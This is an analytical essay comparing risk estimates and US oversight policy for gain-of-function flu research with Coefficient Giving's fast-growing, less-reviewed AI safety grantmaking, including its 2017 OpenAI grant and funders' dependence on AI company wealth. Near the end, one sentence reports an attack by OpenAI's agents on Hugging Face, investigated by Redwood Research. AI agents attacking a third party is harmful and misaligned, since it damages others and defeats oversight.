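Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the experiments, argued that year that their benefits outweighed their risks, partly because a pandemic was more likely to start in nature. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis before the controversy began. Wain-Hobson writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such research.

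In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, although the term also covers a lot of harmless biology. The pause was narrow, and officials identified only 18 of the NIH's more than 250 active projects on these viruses that it might cover. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause until someone with no stake in the answer had measured the risk. The paper did not call for a permanent end to all the paused work, and it included a rough calculation to show that the risk could be measured.

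### The risk from one laboratory in one year

The calculation has three inputs:

1. **The chance that a worker catches the virus.** US records for 2004 to 2010 show four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years of work. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
2. **The chance that the infection spreads out of control.** One simulation put this at 10% to 20%, and simpler models range from 5% to 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that a laboratory starts a pandemic in any given year.
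3. **The number of deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion in 2014. If the virus killed between 1% and 60% of the people it infected, the toll would be between about 17 million and 1.6 billion.

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the three figures to get an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They printed the range in the third step as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million appears to be a mistake, because their final 2,000 follows only from a number close to 17 million. The results are averages over many laboratory-years, almost all with no deaths and a very few with millions.

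The estimated risk of a laboratory infection depends on which accident records are used. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work in its own laboratories, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have about a 10% chance of an infection each year, 50 times the 0.2% estimated from other records.

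Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their estimate might be too high. For example, laboratories doing this work take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The estimate might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, some countries have weaker standards than the United States, and theft and deliberate release are left out.

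### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015, Fouchier estimated the risk at his own laboratory, where ten people had access. He concluded that a worker would catch the virus and pass it on far less often than once every 33 billion years. Comparing his inputs with those of the first estimate above shows where the difference arises.

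| What Fouchier changed | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so he assumes fewer than one | 4 |
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 in the US records | 3.4 |
| Airtight equipment, extra training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of workers, 65% effective | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure, 80% effective | 5 |
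| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |

The first five changes make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make its spread 20,000 times less likely, for a combined factor of about 40 million. Three of the factors, the 10 and the two 100s, multiply to 100,000. Without them, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. Fouchier had clinical data on the effectiveness of vaccines and drugs, but he acknowledged that he had assumed the factor of 10 because nobody had measured the effect of the extra precautions.

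Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary and disputed most of the others. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they started with. The 0.2% also came partly from laboratories that already vaccinated and treated their workers, so Fouchier counted some of that protection twice. From clinical data, they estimated that a vaccinated and treated worker would be five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

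They also pointed to three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. Vaccination and training in the first laboratory do not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material, who do not know it is dangerous.

Multiplying Fouchier's factors together also assumes that the protections fail independently, but the laboratory can use several of them, including drugs and quarantine, only if somebody notices the exposure. If 1% of infections went unnoticed and spread as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, the overall chance of spread would be about 200 times Fouchier's figure, however well the laboratory handled the other 99%.

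Fouchier also considered the estimated death tolls unrealistic. People with mild H5N1 infections may never see a doctor, so the true death rate could be far below 60%, and no ferret that caught the altered virus through the air had died. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that only six ferrets had caught it that way, and that zero deaths among six animals is compatible with a death rate of up to 46%. They agreed that the human death rate was unsettled.

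Fouchier was right that a specialised laboratory should be safer than an average one, but 33 billion years is not a believable figure for any activity that relies on people following procedures. A government can treat the danger as serious without deciding who is right. If an official gives Fouchier's estimate a 90% chance of being correct and the higher estimate a 10% chance, the expected toll is still 200 to 140,000 deaths per laboratory-year. When a calculated risk is this small, most of the real risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

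### What the experiments are good for

Supporters say the experiments improve surveillance, because health authorities examining viruses from birds or patients can look for the mutations that helped the laboratory viruses spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote CDC specialists who sent teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in H5N1 there, and who treated similar signs in another bird flu, H7N9, as evidence of an immediate pandemic threat. Governments could also use the mutations to decide which viruses need a vaccine before a pandemic begins. Finally, the experiments proved that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals with only a few changes.

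Lipsitch and Inglesby accept the proof but doubt that it changed any decisions. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the experiments, and nobody's preparations seemed to change afterwards. They also consider the warning signs unreliable, because the same mutation can have different effects in different viruses. The virus that caused the 2009 flu pandemic lacked one of the best-known signs, so a surveillance team relying on that sign might have overlooked the virus. As of 2014, nobody had identified a pandemic flu strain in advance.

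Fouchier's defence of the work's safety weakens the case for its usefulness. He argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly between people. If so, the mutations in those viruses are also a poor guide to which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that a quarter of the altered viruses are dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate and still be very high, but health authorities using the results would target the wrong virus at least three times out of four. They add that Fouchier had earlier described the virus he made as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

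Fouchier answers that scientists can learn basic principles from ferrets, as they do from laboratory mice, as long as they validate the results before applying them to humans. This is a sensible defence of the experiments as basic science, but a weaker justification for using them to choose vaccines or send out response teams.

Safer methods could supply much of the benefit. Scientists had already identified one of the main warning signs before these experiments began. The same money could pay for better vaccines and treatments, wider surveillance, or studies of flu transmission that do not create new pandemic threats. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that a funder should compare the whole flu portfolio with and without the dangerous experiments, rather than compare the experiments with doing nothing. The alternatives could also produce unforeseen discoveries, which supporters sometimes cite as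 a reason to fund the dangerous experiments.

Neither side put a number on the benefits, but the minimum needed to offset the risk can be calculated. An accident would add to the danger from natural pandemics, so the research has to reduce that danger by more than it adds. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics occur about once every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3.3% a year, and concluded that nature is a far greater danger than any laboratory, which is true even on his critics' figures. If accidental and natural pandemics were equally severe, a laboratory with a 0.1% annual chance of causing a pandemic would have to prevent 3% of the harm from natural ones to break even. At 0.01%, it would have to prevent 0.3%, and on Fouchier's estimate of the risk, hardly any.

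### Why a portfolio does not dilute this risk

Funding many laboratories increases the danger almost in proportion to their number. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) calculates the chance that a virus escapes through an infected worker at least once over about ten years.

| Chance of escape per laboratory-year | One laboratory | 30 laboratories |
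|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (US accident records) | 2% | 45% |
| 0.02% (ten times safer) | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001% (Fouchier's analysis) | 0.001% | 0.03% |

In one of Klotz's examples, 30 laboratories together have a 3-in-100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 140 million people, which gives an expected toll of 4,200 deaths. That chance follows from Fouchier's infection rate if one infection in ten spreads widely.

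The benefits do not grow with the number of laboratories as the risk does, because a second laboratory that finds the same warning signs adds little. If the risk is 0.1% per laboratory-year, ten laboratories would use up a 1% cap on total risk in a single year. On Fouchier's figures, they would never come close to it. A risk budget is of little use when the people dividing it disagree by a factor of 40 million about each project's risk.

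Another project's success cannot make up for an outbreak caused by an experiment. Most of the people killed would have had no say in the experiment and would live in countries that had not funded it, whereas the volunteers in Operation Warp Speed's vaccine trials agreed to take part.

A project can also be dangerous when it succeeds. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories contained dangerous viruses because their experiments worked. Success created a second risk, because other people could misuse the published results. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that published knowledge stays available forever, so a government has to consider who might be able to use it decades later as well as who could use it today.

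The number of laboratories also matters when each one decides alone whether to go ahead, because one mistaken decision is enough to cause harm. Suppose an experiment would do more harm than good, and ten groups could do it. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the experiment is worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. With 20 groups, it is 88%. The chance of at least one success in a portfolio of long shots rises with the number of projects in the same way.

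When several groups can each decide alone whether to run an experiment, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that has most overestimated the benefits, even if every group is careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. They propose that each group give weight to the others' judgement, for example by going ahead only if most of the groups would, although the majority is sometimes wrong. A rule that let any single objector block an experiment would stop too many useful ones.

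Laboratories cannot defer to one another if they don't know who is considering the same work. Lipsitch and Inglesby observed in 2014 that countries usually learned of such research elsewhere only when a journal published it. They also expected the prestige of the first experiments to attract less experienced laboratories.

### Review before funding, from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 the US government replaced the pause with review before funding. When the NIH wanted to fund an experiment likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, officials from its parent department first had to weigh the risks and benefits, and consider whether researchers could answer the same question by a safer method. By 2019 they had approved further work by both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories without publishing their reasons.

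A policy issued in 2024 combined this system with older rules on research that people could misuse. In May 2025, just as that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a June 2025 notice on terminating or suspending such projects.

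The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director calls this the first explicit prohibition of such work.

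Experiments that only might have these results can still be funded after two reviews. Researchers and a committee at their own institution first assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid creating anything dangerous. A single independent body that serves every federal agency then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. If an approved project unexpectedly starts to meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

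The new system will not be complete before the end of 2026 unless institutions set up their committees early. The government had 90 days, until 18 October, to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the reviews are in place.

Scientists disagree about the policy. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and the separate treatment of uncertain cases, because no list could cover everything biologists might do. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter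 rules worry that vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund.

The policy sets no acceptable probability of an outbreak, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a risk is "substantial". It is also unclear how much the benefits count, because the policy describes this research as work that nobody should do in any circumstance, but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. In an emergency, officials can request a faster review, within 30 days, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, which is largely what the reviewers have to decide.

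Outside review has still helped by taking the final judgement away from the people whose careers depend on the experiment. The 2014 pause also showed that officials could stop a few dangerous projects and leave most flu research alone. A single review body for all agencies reduces the unilateralist's curse within the US government, because a researcher it turns down cannot try a more optimistic agency instead.

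We can't observe how much danger the reviews have prevented. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, stopping 18 laboratories for three years would avoid a 0.5% to 5% chance of a pandemic. That probably overstates what the pause achieved, since some of the 18 projects were less dangerous than those figures assume, and officials were soon negotiating to release some of them from the pause. On Fouchier's figures, the pause prevented almost nothing, and years without an outbreak are consistent with either estimate.

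Reviewers also depend on researchers to tell them which projects are dangerous. Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist makes the first assessment, and someone at the institution certifies it. Funding agencies check these statements, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of those that say a project is not dangerous. These checks are better than trust alone, but a scientist who sincerely underestimates the risk may persuade an auditor who knows less about the experiment. A similar problem arises when AI developers judge whether their own tests are safe.

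The largest gap is research funded from other sources. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the government acknowledges it would need a new law to stop all such work in the United States. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must monitor and report dangerous work that others fund, but the policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent oversight. Abroad, the US government's influence depends mainly on its grants. In 2015 Fouchier disclosed that both the NIH and the European Union funded his research on flu transmission, so it might have continued without American money.

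## Coefficient Giving and its grants for AI safety

Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. Much of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has also reduced its review of these grants, and a typical one now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Its leaders think that AI could transform the world within a few years, so a slow decision might come too late to help. American officials, by contrast, have added review for some risky pathogen experiments, which they now send to independent reviewers before funding them.

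### Hits-based giving in 2016 and today

In 2016 Open Philanthropy argued that philanthropists are well placed to back long shots because, unlike governments and companies, they do not have to satisfy voters or make a profit. It compared its approach to venture capital, in which a few very successful investments pay for many failures. As examples of gifts that had changed history, it cited the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of research behind the Green Revolution in farming and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

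Another example was the money that helped build the conservative legal movement in the United States. Open Philanthropy said it had chosen its examples for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good. In the current version of the essay, Coefficient Giving has replaced the legal movement with the polio vaccine, a better model for a funder that wants to help people. But the original example shows that a gift can have an enormous effect without everyone agreeing that it was a hit.

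Open Philanthropy also rejected several ordinary safeguards because it thought they would rule out some of the best opportunities. Staff would not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, avoid controversy or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. They also would not go to great lengths to avoid conflicts of interest, since the best ideas might come from friends who shared their values. They did have to tell decision-makers about their relationships, look for the best counterarguments, and consult colleagues with no personal connection to the grant. According to a note added later, the organisation stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with its partners in August 2017, so outsiders now have to trust that the internal disclosures work.

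Coefficient still doesn't require evidence or consensus, but it has become more cautious. Staff will not fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like. They forecast the odds of success and later check how accurate their forecasts were. Coefficient expects some grants to have no impact and many to do about as well as predicted, which sounds quite different from expecting nine in ten to fail. It also warns that failed bets can have "real costs", without explaining what they are. The essay describes an appetite for risk but does not set a tolerance, because Coefficient aims for an acceptable worst case without defining acceptable.

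### Known hits and misses

Coefficient describes three of its bets as hits. In 2017 it began funding large-scale work at David Baker's laboratory, which was applying AI to protein design, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which has since helped loosen limits on housebuilding in California and New York City. It also supported campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

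Coefficient Giving also names some disappointments. Work on gene drives, which spread a chosen genetic change through a wild population, has advanced the science of fighting malaria but has not yet saved lives. After Covid-19, Coefficient supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but the government never authorised most of the proposed funding. Some of its science projects stalled, and others finished without advancing their fields.

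All of these grants failed harmlessly: they achieved less than staff had hoped. Coefficient gives no example of a grant that left the world worse off. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI, which some critics consider harmful, is in neither list.

Three successes are weak evidence of the hit rate unless they are compared with all the grants that did not succeed. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study comparing foundations that take long shots with funders that follow the evidence. He worried that a hits-based funder with poor judgement would in effect be giving at random. A volunteer took on the project, but Wildeford reported in August 2017 that it was not feasible because most large foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and existing records usually began after 2000.

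Even complete records would not settle whether AI safety grants had succeeded, because the main purpose of such a grant is to stop something from happening. A funder cannot count that the way it can count hens or houses. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for prospective founders of AI safety organisations warns that avoiding a catastrophe is an outcome "nearly impossible to measure".

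### What urgency changed

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives the amounts it has committed:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

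Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking cites two reasons for moving quickly. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before, perhaps within a few years. A wave of new donations may also be coming, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. Money that arrives today is therefore worth more than money that arrives in two years. Coefficient is unsure about both predictions but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI develops more slowly.

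Coefficient Giving's staff have shortened their investigations and removed steps that caused delay. In one case they approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. According to *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he is using his new institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety research and hopes to hire 10 to 30 of them by January. Coefficient had also moved quickly before, once taking a grant from proposal to approval in three days.

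Coefficient Giving is also trying to create new organisations through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders. The project uses talent scouts and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Its staff argue that AI needs institutions like aviation's incident investigators and certification authorities.

Tailwind offers founders money in three stages. They can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and eventually $20 million to more than $200 million to expand it. Founders can apply for the next stage before completing the current one. If an idea is going well after three months, Coefficient wants them to apply for more money. This avoids holding back a good team, but three months is rarely long enough to find out whether an approach to AI safety works. Promising applicants give a short pitch,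 and Coefficient tries to decide soon afterwards.

The economists who advised on Covid-19 vaccines could compare the cost of a month's delay with the price of a factory. Coefficient has no comparable figure for delays in AI safety, so it cannot easily calculate how much checking is worth giving up for a faster decision.

### More money, larger grants and fewer checks

Coefficient is spending more, making larger grants and checking each one less. These changes often occur together, but they affect risk differently.

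Spending more on projects of the same quality produces more successes and more failures. As in the earlier arithmetic, the successes increasingly duplicate one another, while any expected harm keeps adding up.

In *The Flood*, Leicht worries about how donations from newly rich employees of AI companies will affect American AI policy. Only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to use the money, and he thinks that visibly giving them too much could provoke a backlash against the whole cause. The total could therefore be harmful even if each donation were reasonable on its own. He would prefer donors to build a wider range of organisations first.

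Larger grants concentrate risk in fewer projects. Most of Coefficient's grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. If $160 million could instead pay for 16 independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 81%. A single project needs a higher chance of success than that to compete, or a much more valuable result, but some research may be impossible on a small budget.

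A large grant is not necessarily more dangerous than several small ones, because one well-run laboratory may have fewer accidents than 16 inexperienced ones. But Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, which can let them run experiments on more capable systems. When a larger grant is used this way, the worst possible outcome gets worse. Large organisations are also harder to close, because many people depend on them for their jobs.

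Reducing the number of checks changes which projects get funded. Suppose 95 of 100 proposals are unusual but useful, and the other 5 would do serious harm. Each reviewer independently approves 70% of the useful proposals and 40% of the harmful ones, and a proposal gets funded only if every reviewer approves it.

| Approvals needed | Useful projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
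| Three | 32.6 | 0.32 |
| Two | 46.6 | 0.80 |

Removing the third reviewer adds 14 useful projects and about half a harmful one. This is worthwhile unless the damage from a harmful project is at least 29 times the benefit of a useful one. If the five bad proposals were useless rather than harmful, the third reviewer would waste time and block many good projects. This supports Coefficient's view that requiring consensus filters out unusual ideas.

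The effects of these changes also multiply. If the number of proposals triples and the funder also removes a reviewer, the expected number of harmful projects rises from 0.32 to 2.4. This example probably overstates how much a third reviewer helps, since colleagues with similar opinions tend to miss the same dangers. A senior manager who reads only a short summary may add more delay than scrutiny.

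A funder could keep most of the speed by fast-tracking only grants that would do little harm if they failed. Tsimerman's grant seems a good candidate, because if his institute fails, the most likely loss is some money and the mathematicians' time. A project that would run dangerous experiments, or help a company build more powerful AI, deserves another reviewer even if its expected benefit is high. Coefficient says it removed review steps especially for grants that were clearly above its bar (the minimum expected return it requires), but some of those grants could still have a terrible worst case.

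### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy then proposed general funding and a partnership, in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

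Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI. It thought the risks from AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk. It also found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, so a close relationship with a leading laboratory seemed more useful than paying for any particular line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage work on alignment and on future policy problems.

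In its published reasons, Open Philanthropy wrote much less about what could go wrong. It mentioned an earlier disagreement over whether distributing AI widely was safe. It did not discuss whether the grant might help OpenAI develop dangerous systems sooner, although Open Philanthropy's own method called for estimating the damage a misguided project could do. Its staff may have considered this privately, since the page only summarised their reasoning.

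Personal relationships also made it harder to judge the grant objectively. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant.

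Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews each year and planned a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. The main questions were whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of these reviews. It also seems to have made no further grants to OpenAI, but that doesn't show what it concluded, because OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 and could then raise money from investors, which made another grant less useful.

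Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

Defenders of the grant think $30 million was a low price for influence over a company that became so important. They argue that the board seat helped make OpenAI take alignment more seriously. In July 2023 the company promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on alignment over the next four years. This was a large commitment at the time, but if OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold each year, the same amount would be less than 0.1% of its total four years later. It is also hard to know whether OpenAI would have made the promise without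 the grant.

Critics reply that the board failed when it mattered most, and that the grant sped up a dangerous race. OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million. A yearly instalment of $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that. Critics also argue that the grant made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people worried about AI risk to work there, some of them on making its systems more powerful.

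The effect on recruitment may have mattered more than the money. One defender of the grant guessed that people concerned about AI safety who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He did not think the grant was responsible for most of them being there, and still considered it quite possibly the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made. Someone who attributed more of the recruitment to the grant could accept the rest of his reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

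Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had made the world worse, and suspected that a company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He also stressed that the grant had given the funder a role in OpenAI's early decisions as well as supporting its work.

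Some critics wanted everyone involved in Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to lose their influence over AI safety. Others objected that this would teach funders to avoid any visible risk, since few people notice the good opportunities a cautious funder misses. It is fairer to judge the decision by what Open Philanthropy knew at the time and how seriously it took the objections. On that basis, the board seat was a reasonable long shot, but the public case for it was incomplete because it left out the most obvious way the grant could do harm.

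### When nobody knows whether a project helps

The dispute over the OpenAI grant is an example of sign uncertainty. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the grant's overall effect was positive or negative, which is a more basic disagreement than one about its size.

Suppose the board seat reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and each month by which the grant sped up AI increased that chance by 0.05 points. The grant then did more good than harm only if it sped up AI by less than two months. Nobody can measure these numbers, and small changes in them would make the grant one of the worst instead of one of the best.

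*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Luc Brinkman et al., 2026) quotes Karnofsky on the same problem in his own career. He thinks an AI safety worker's chance of having a positive overall effect is probably even lower than 51%, although he still considers AI safety a great cause. The paper also reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons.

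A portfolio helps much less with sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a grant will do good or harm) than with ordinary failure. Suppose a funder makes 100 independent grants, each with a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. On average the portfolio does two units of net good, but it has only about a 54% chance of doing more good than harm, about a 38% chance of doing more harm than good, and about an 8% chance of doing equal amounts of each. If the harmful grants did nothing instead, the portfolio would be almost certain to do some good.

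With 10,000 such grants, the chance of doing more good than harm would rise to about 98%. No AI safety funder makes that many grants, and many of the grants funders do make rely on the same assumptions. If cooperating with AI companies turns out to be harmful, for example, every grant that encouraged it could do harm. If the true chance of a grant doing good is 49% rather than 51%, making more grants raises the chance of doing more harm than good overall.

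A funder may still be right to make a grant when it is unclear whether the project will help or harm. Refusing to act can also do harm, and a tiny improvement in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe may be very valuable. But a funder can prefer projects whose effects are easier to predict, or work harder to find out whether a project helps before expanding it. Finding out requires reviews like those planned for the OpenAI grant, and publishing them would let other funders learn from them.

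### Hidden failure and the shortage of funders

Brinkman and his coauthors call a project a hidden failure when it improves nothing and the people running it don't realise this. A research group can have funding, citations and many users while solving the wrong problem or offering a solution that doesn't work. It can even make matters worse while everyone involved believes it is succeeding.

This is a serious objection to hits-based giving because the funder must recognise the hits to expand them. A venture capitalist eventually sees whether a company makes money, but an AI safety funder may see only that a team has hired good people and that others use its work. Under Tailwind's rules, founders can ask for more money once one of their ideas has "gotten traction", but an idea can do that without reducing any risk.

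Brinkman and his co-authors answer that the lack of feedback makes careful thinking more valuable, since experts can often identify specific reasons why a project is unlikely to help. Coefficient similarly wants founders who can explain how their work would reduce catastrophic risk. It also recommends that they talk to people already working on the problem, who may know why an idea won't work or may already be trying it. These precautions are sensible, though experts disagree about some of the field's basic assumptions.

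More independent funders could also help, because one funder's mistake would not affect the whole field. There are few now. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and expects that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, that would average $17 million to $33 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at less than $5 billion. Coefficient's expected total for 2026 alone is more than a fifth of that amount.

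Few grantmakers have time for thorough checks. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes choosing among applicants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb. Coefficient also says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its work, and it is hiring more staff.

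Coefficient Giving encourages other donors to join the field. It sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, chooses not to support. Other donors can fund these projects, and they can also support critics of Coefficient. But with more funders, a harmful project is more likely to find one that approves it by mistake, just as a dangerous experiment is more likely to be run when ten groups each decide alone whether to run it. Funders can reduce this problem by telling one another why they turned a project down, especially if the reason was possible harm.

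### Money that depends on AI companies

Much of the new money for AI safety may come from the companies the field is supposed to scrutinise. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, and only part of it would go to AI safety. The projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

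Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They closed at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). At the offer price, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and his six co-founders together owned shares worth nearly $150 billion. OpenAI has not yet listed.

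A week later, Chen (2026) published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, which contains questions he had written for a strategy meeting in October and comments from about five people. The first question was how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value or revenue, for example 80%, within two years. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low" and reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, had estimated it at 10%, though the commenter would have guessed higher. These are rough guesses, but a fall of that size is likely enough that funders should plan for it.

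Suppose a research group gets 60% of its income from donors whose wealth is entirely in AI shares, and who reduce their giving in proportion to any fall in that wealth. If the shares fell by 80%, the group would lose 48% of its income. Having many such donors would not protect it, because their fortunes would fall together. This shared weakness is hard to see when prices are rising.

Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the field, are heavily exposed to AI. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic at about $500 million in November 2025. They had another $11 billion in personal wealth and about $10 billion in their foundation, so the stake was only about 2% of the total. It has probably become much more valuable since. They have no stake in OpenAI, but a fall in the value of AI companies could also hurt their other investments.

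A crash might matter less than these figures suggest. One commenter on Chen's questions pointed out that safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. Donors with AI shares would tend to have the most money when progress was fastest and safety research was most needed. This is a good argument for holding some AI shares, but their prices can fall without AI becoming less dangerous. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, and investors worry that such spending will never pay for itself. Its shares could collapse for that reason while existing systems remained dangerous and other developers kept improving theirs. Chen also raises the possibility of the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI.

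Donors may also be reluctant to pay for research that could reduce the value of their shares. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and plans to give it more than $70 million over two years. Stan argues that such independent scrutiny increasingly depends on the market value of the companies under investigation. An AI company employee who sincerely wants strict oversight might still find it hard to fund a campaign that would halve their wealth.

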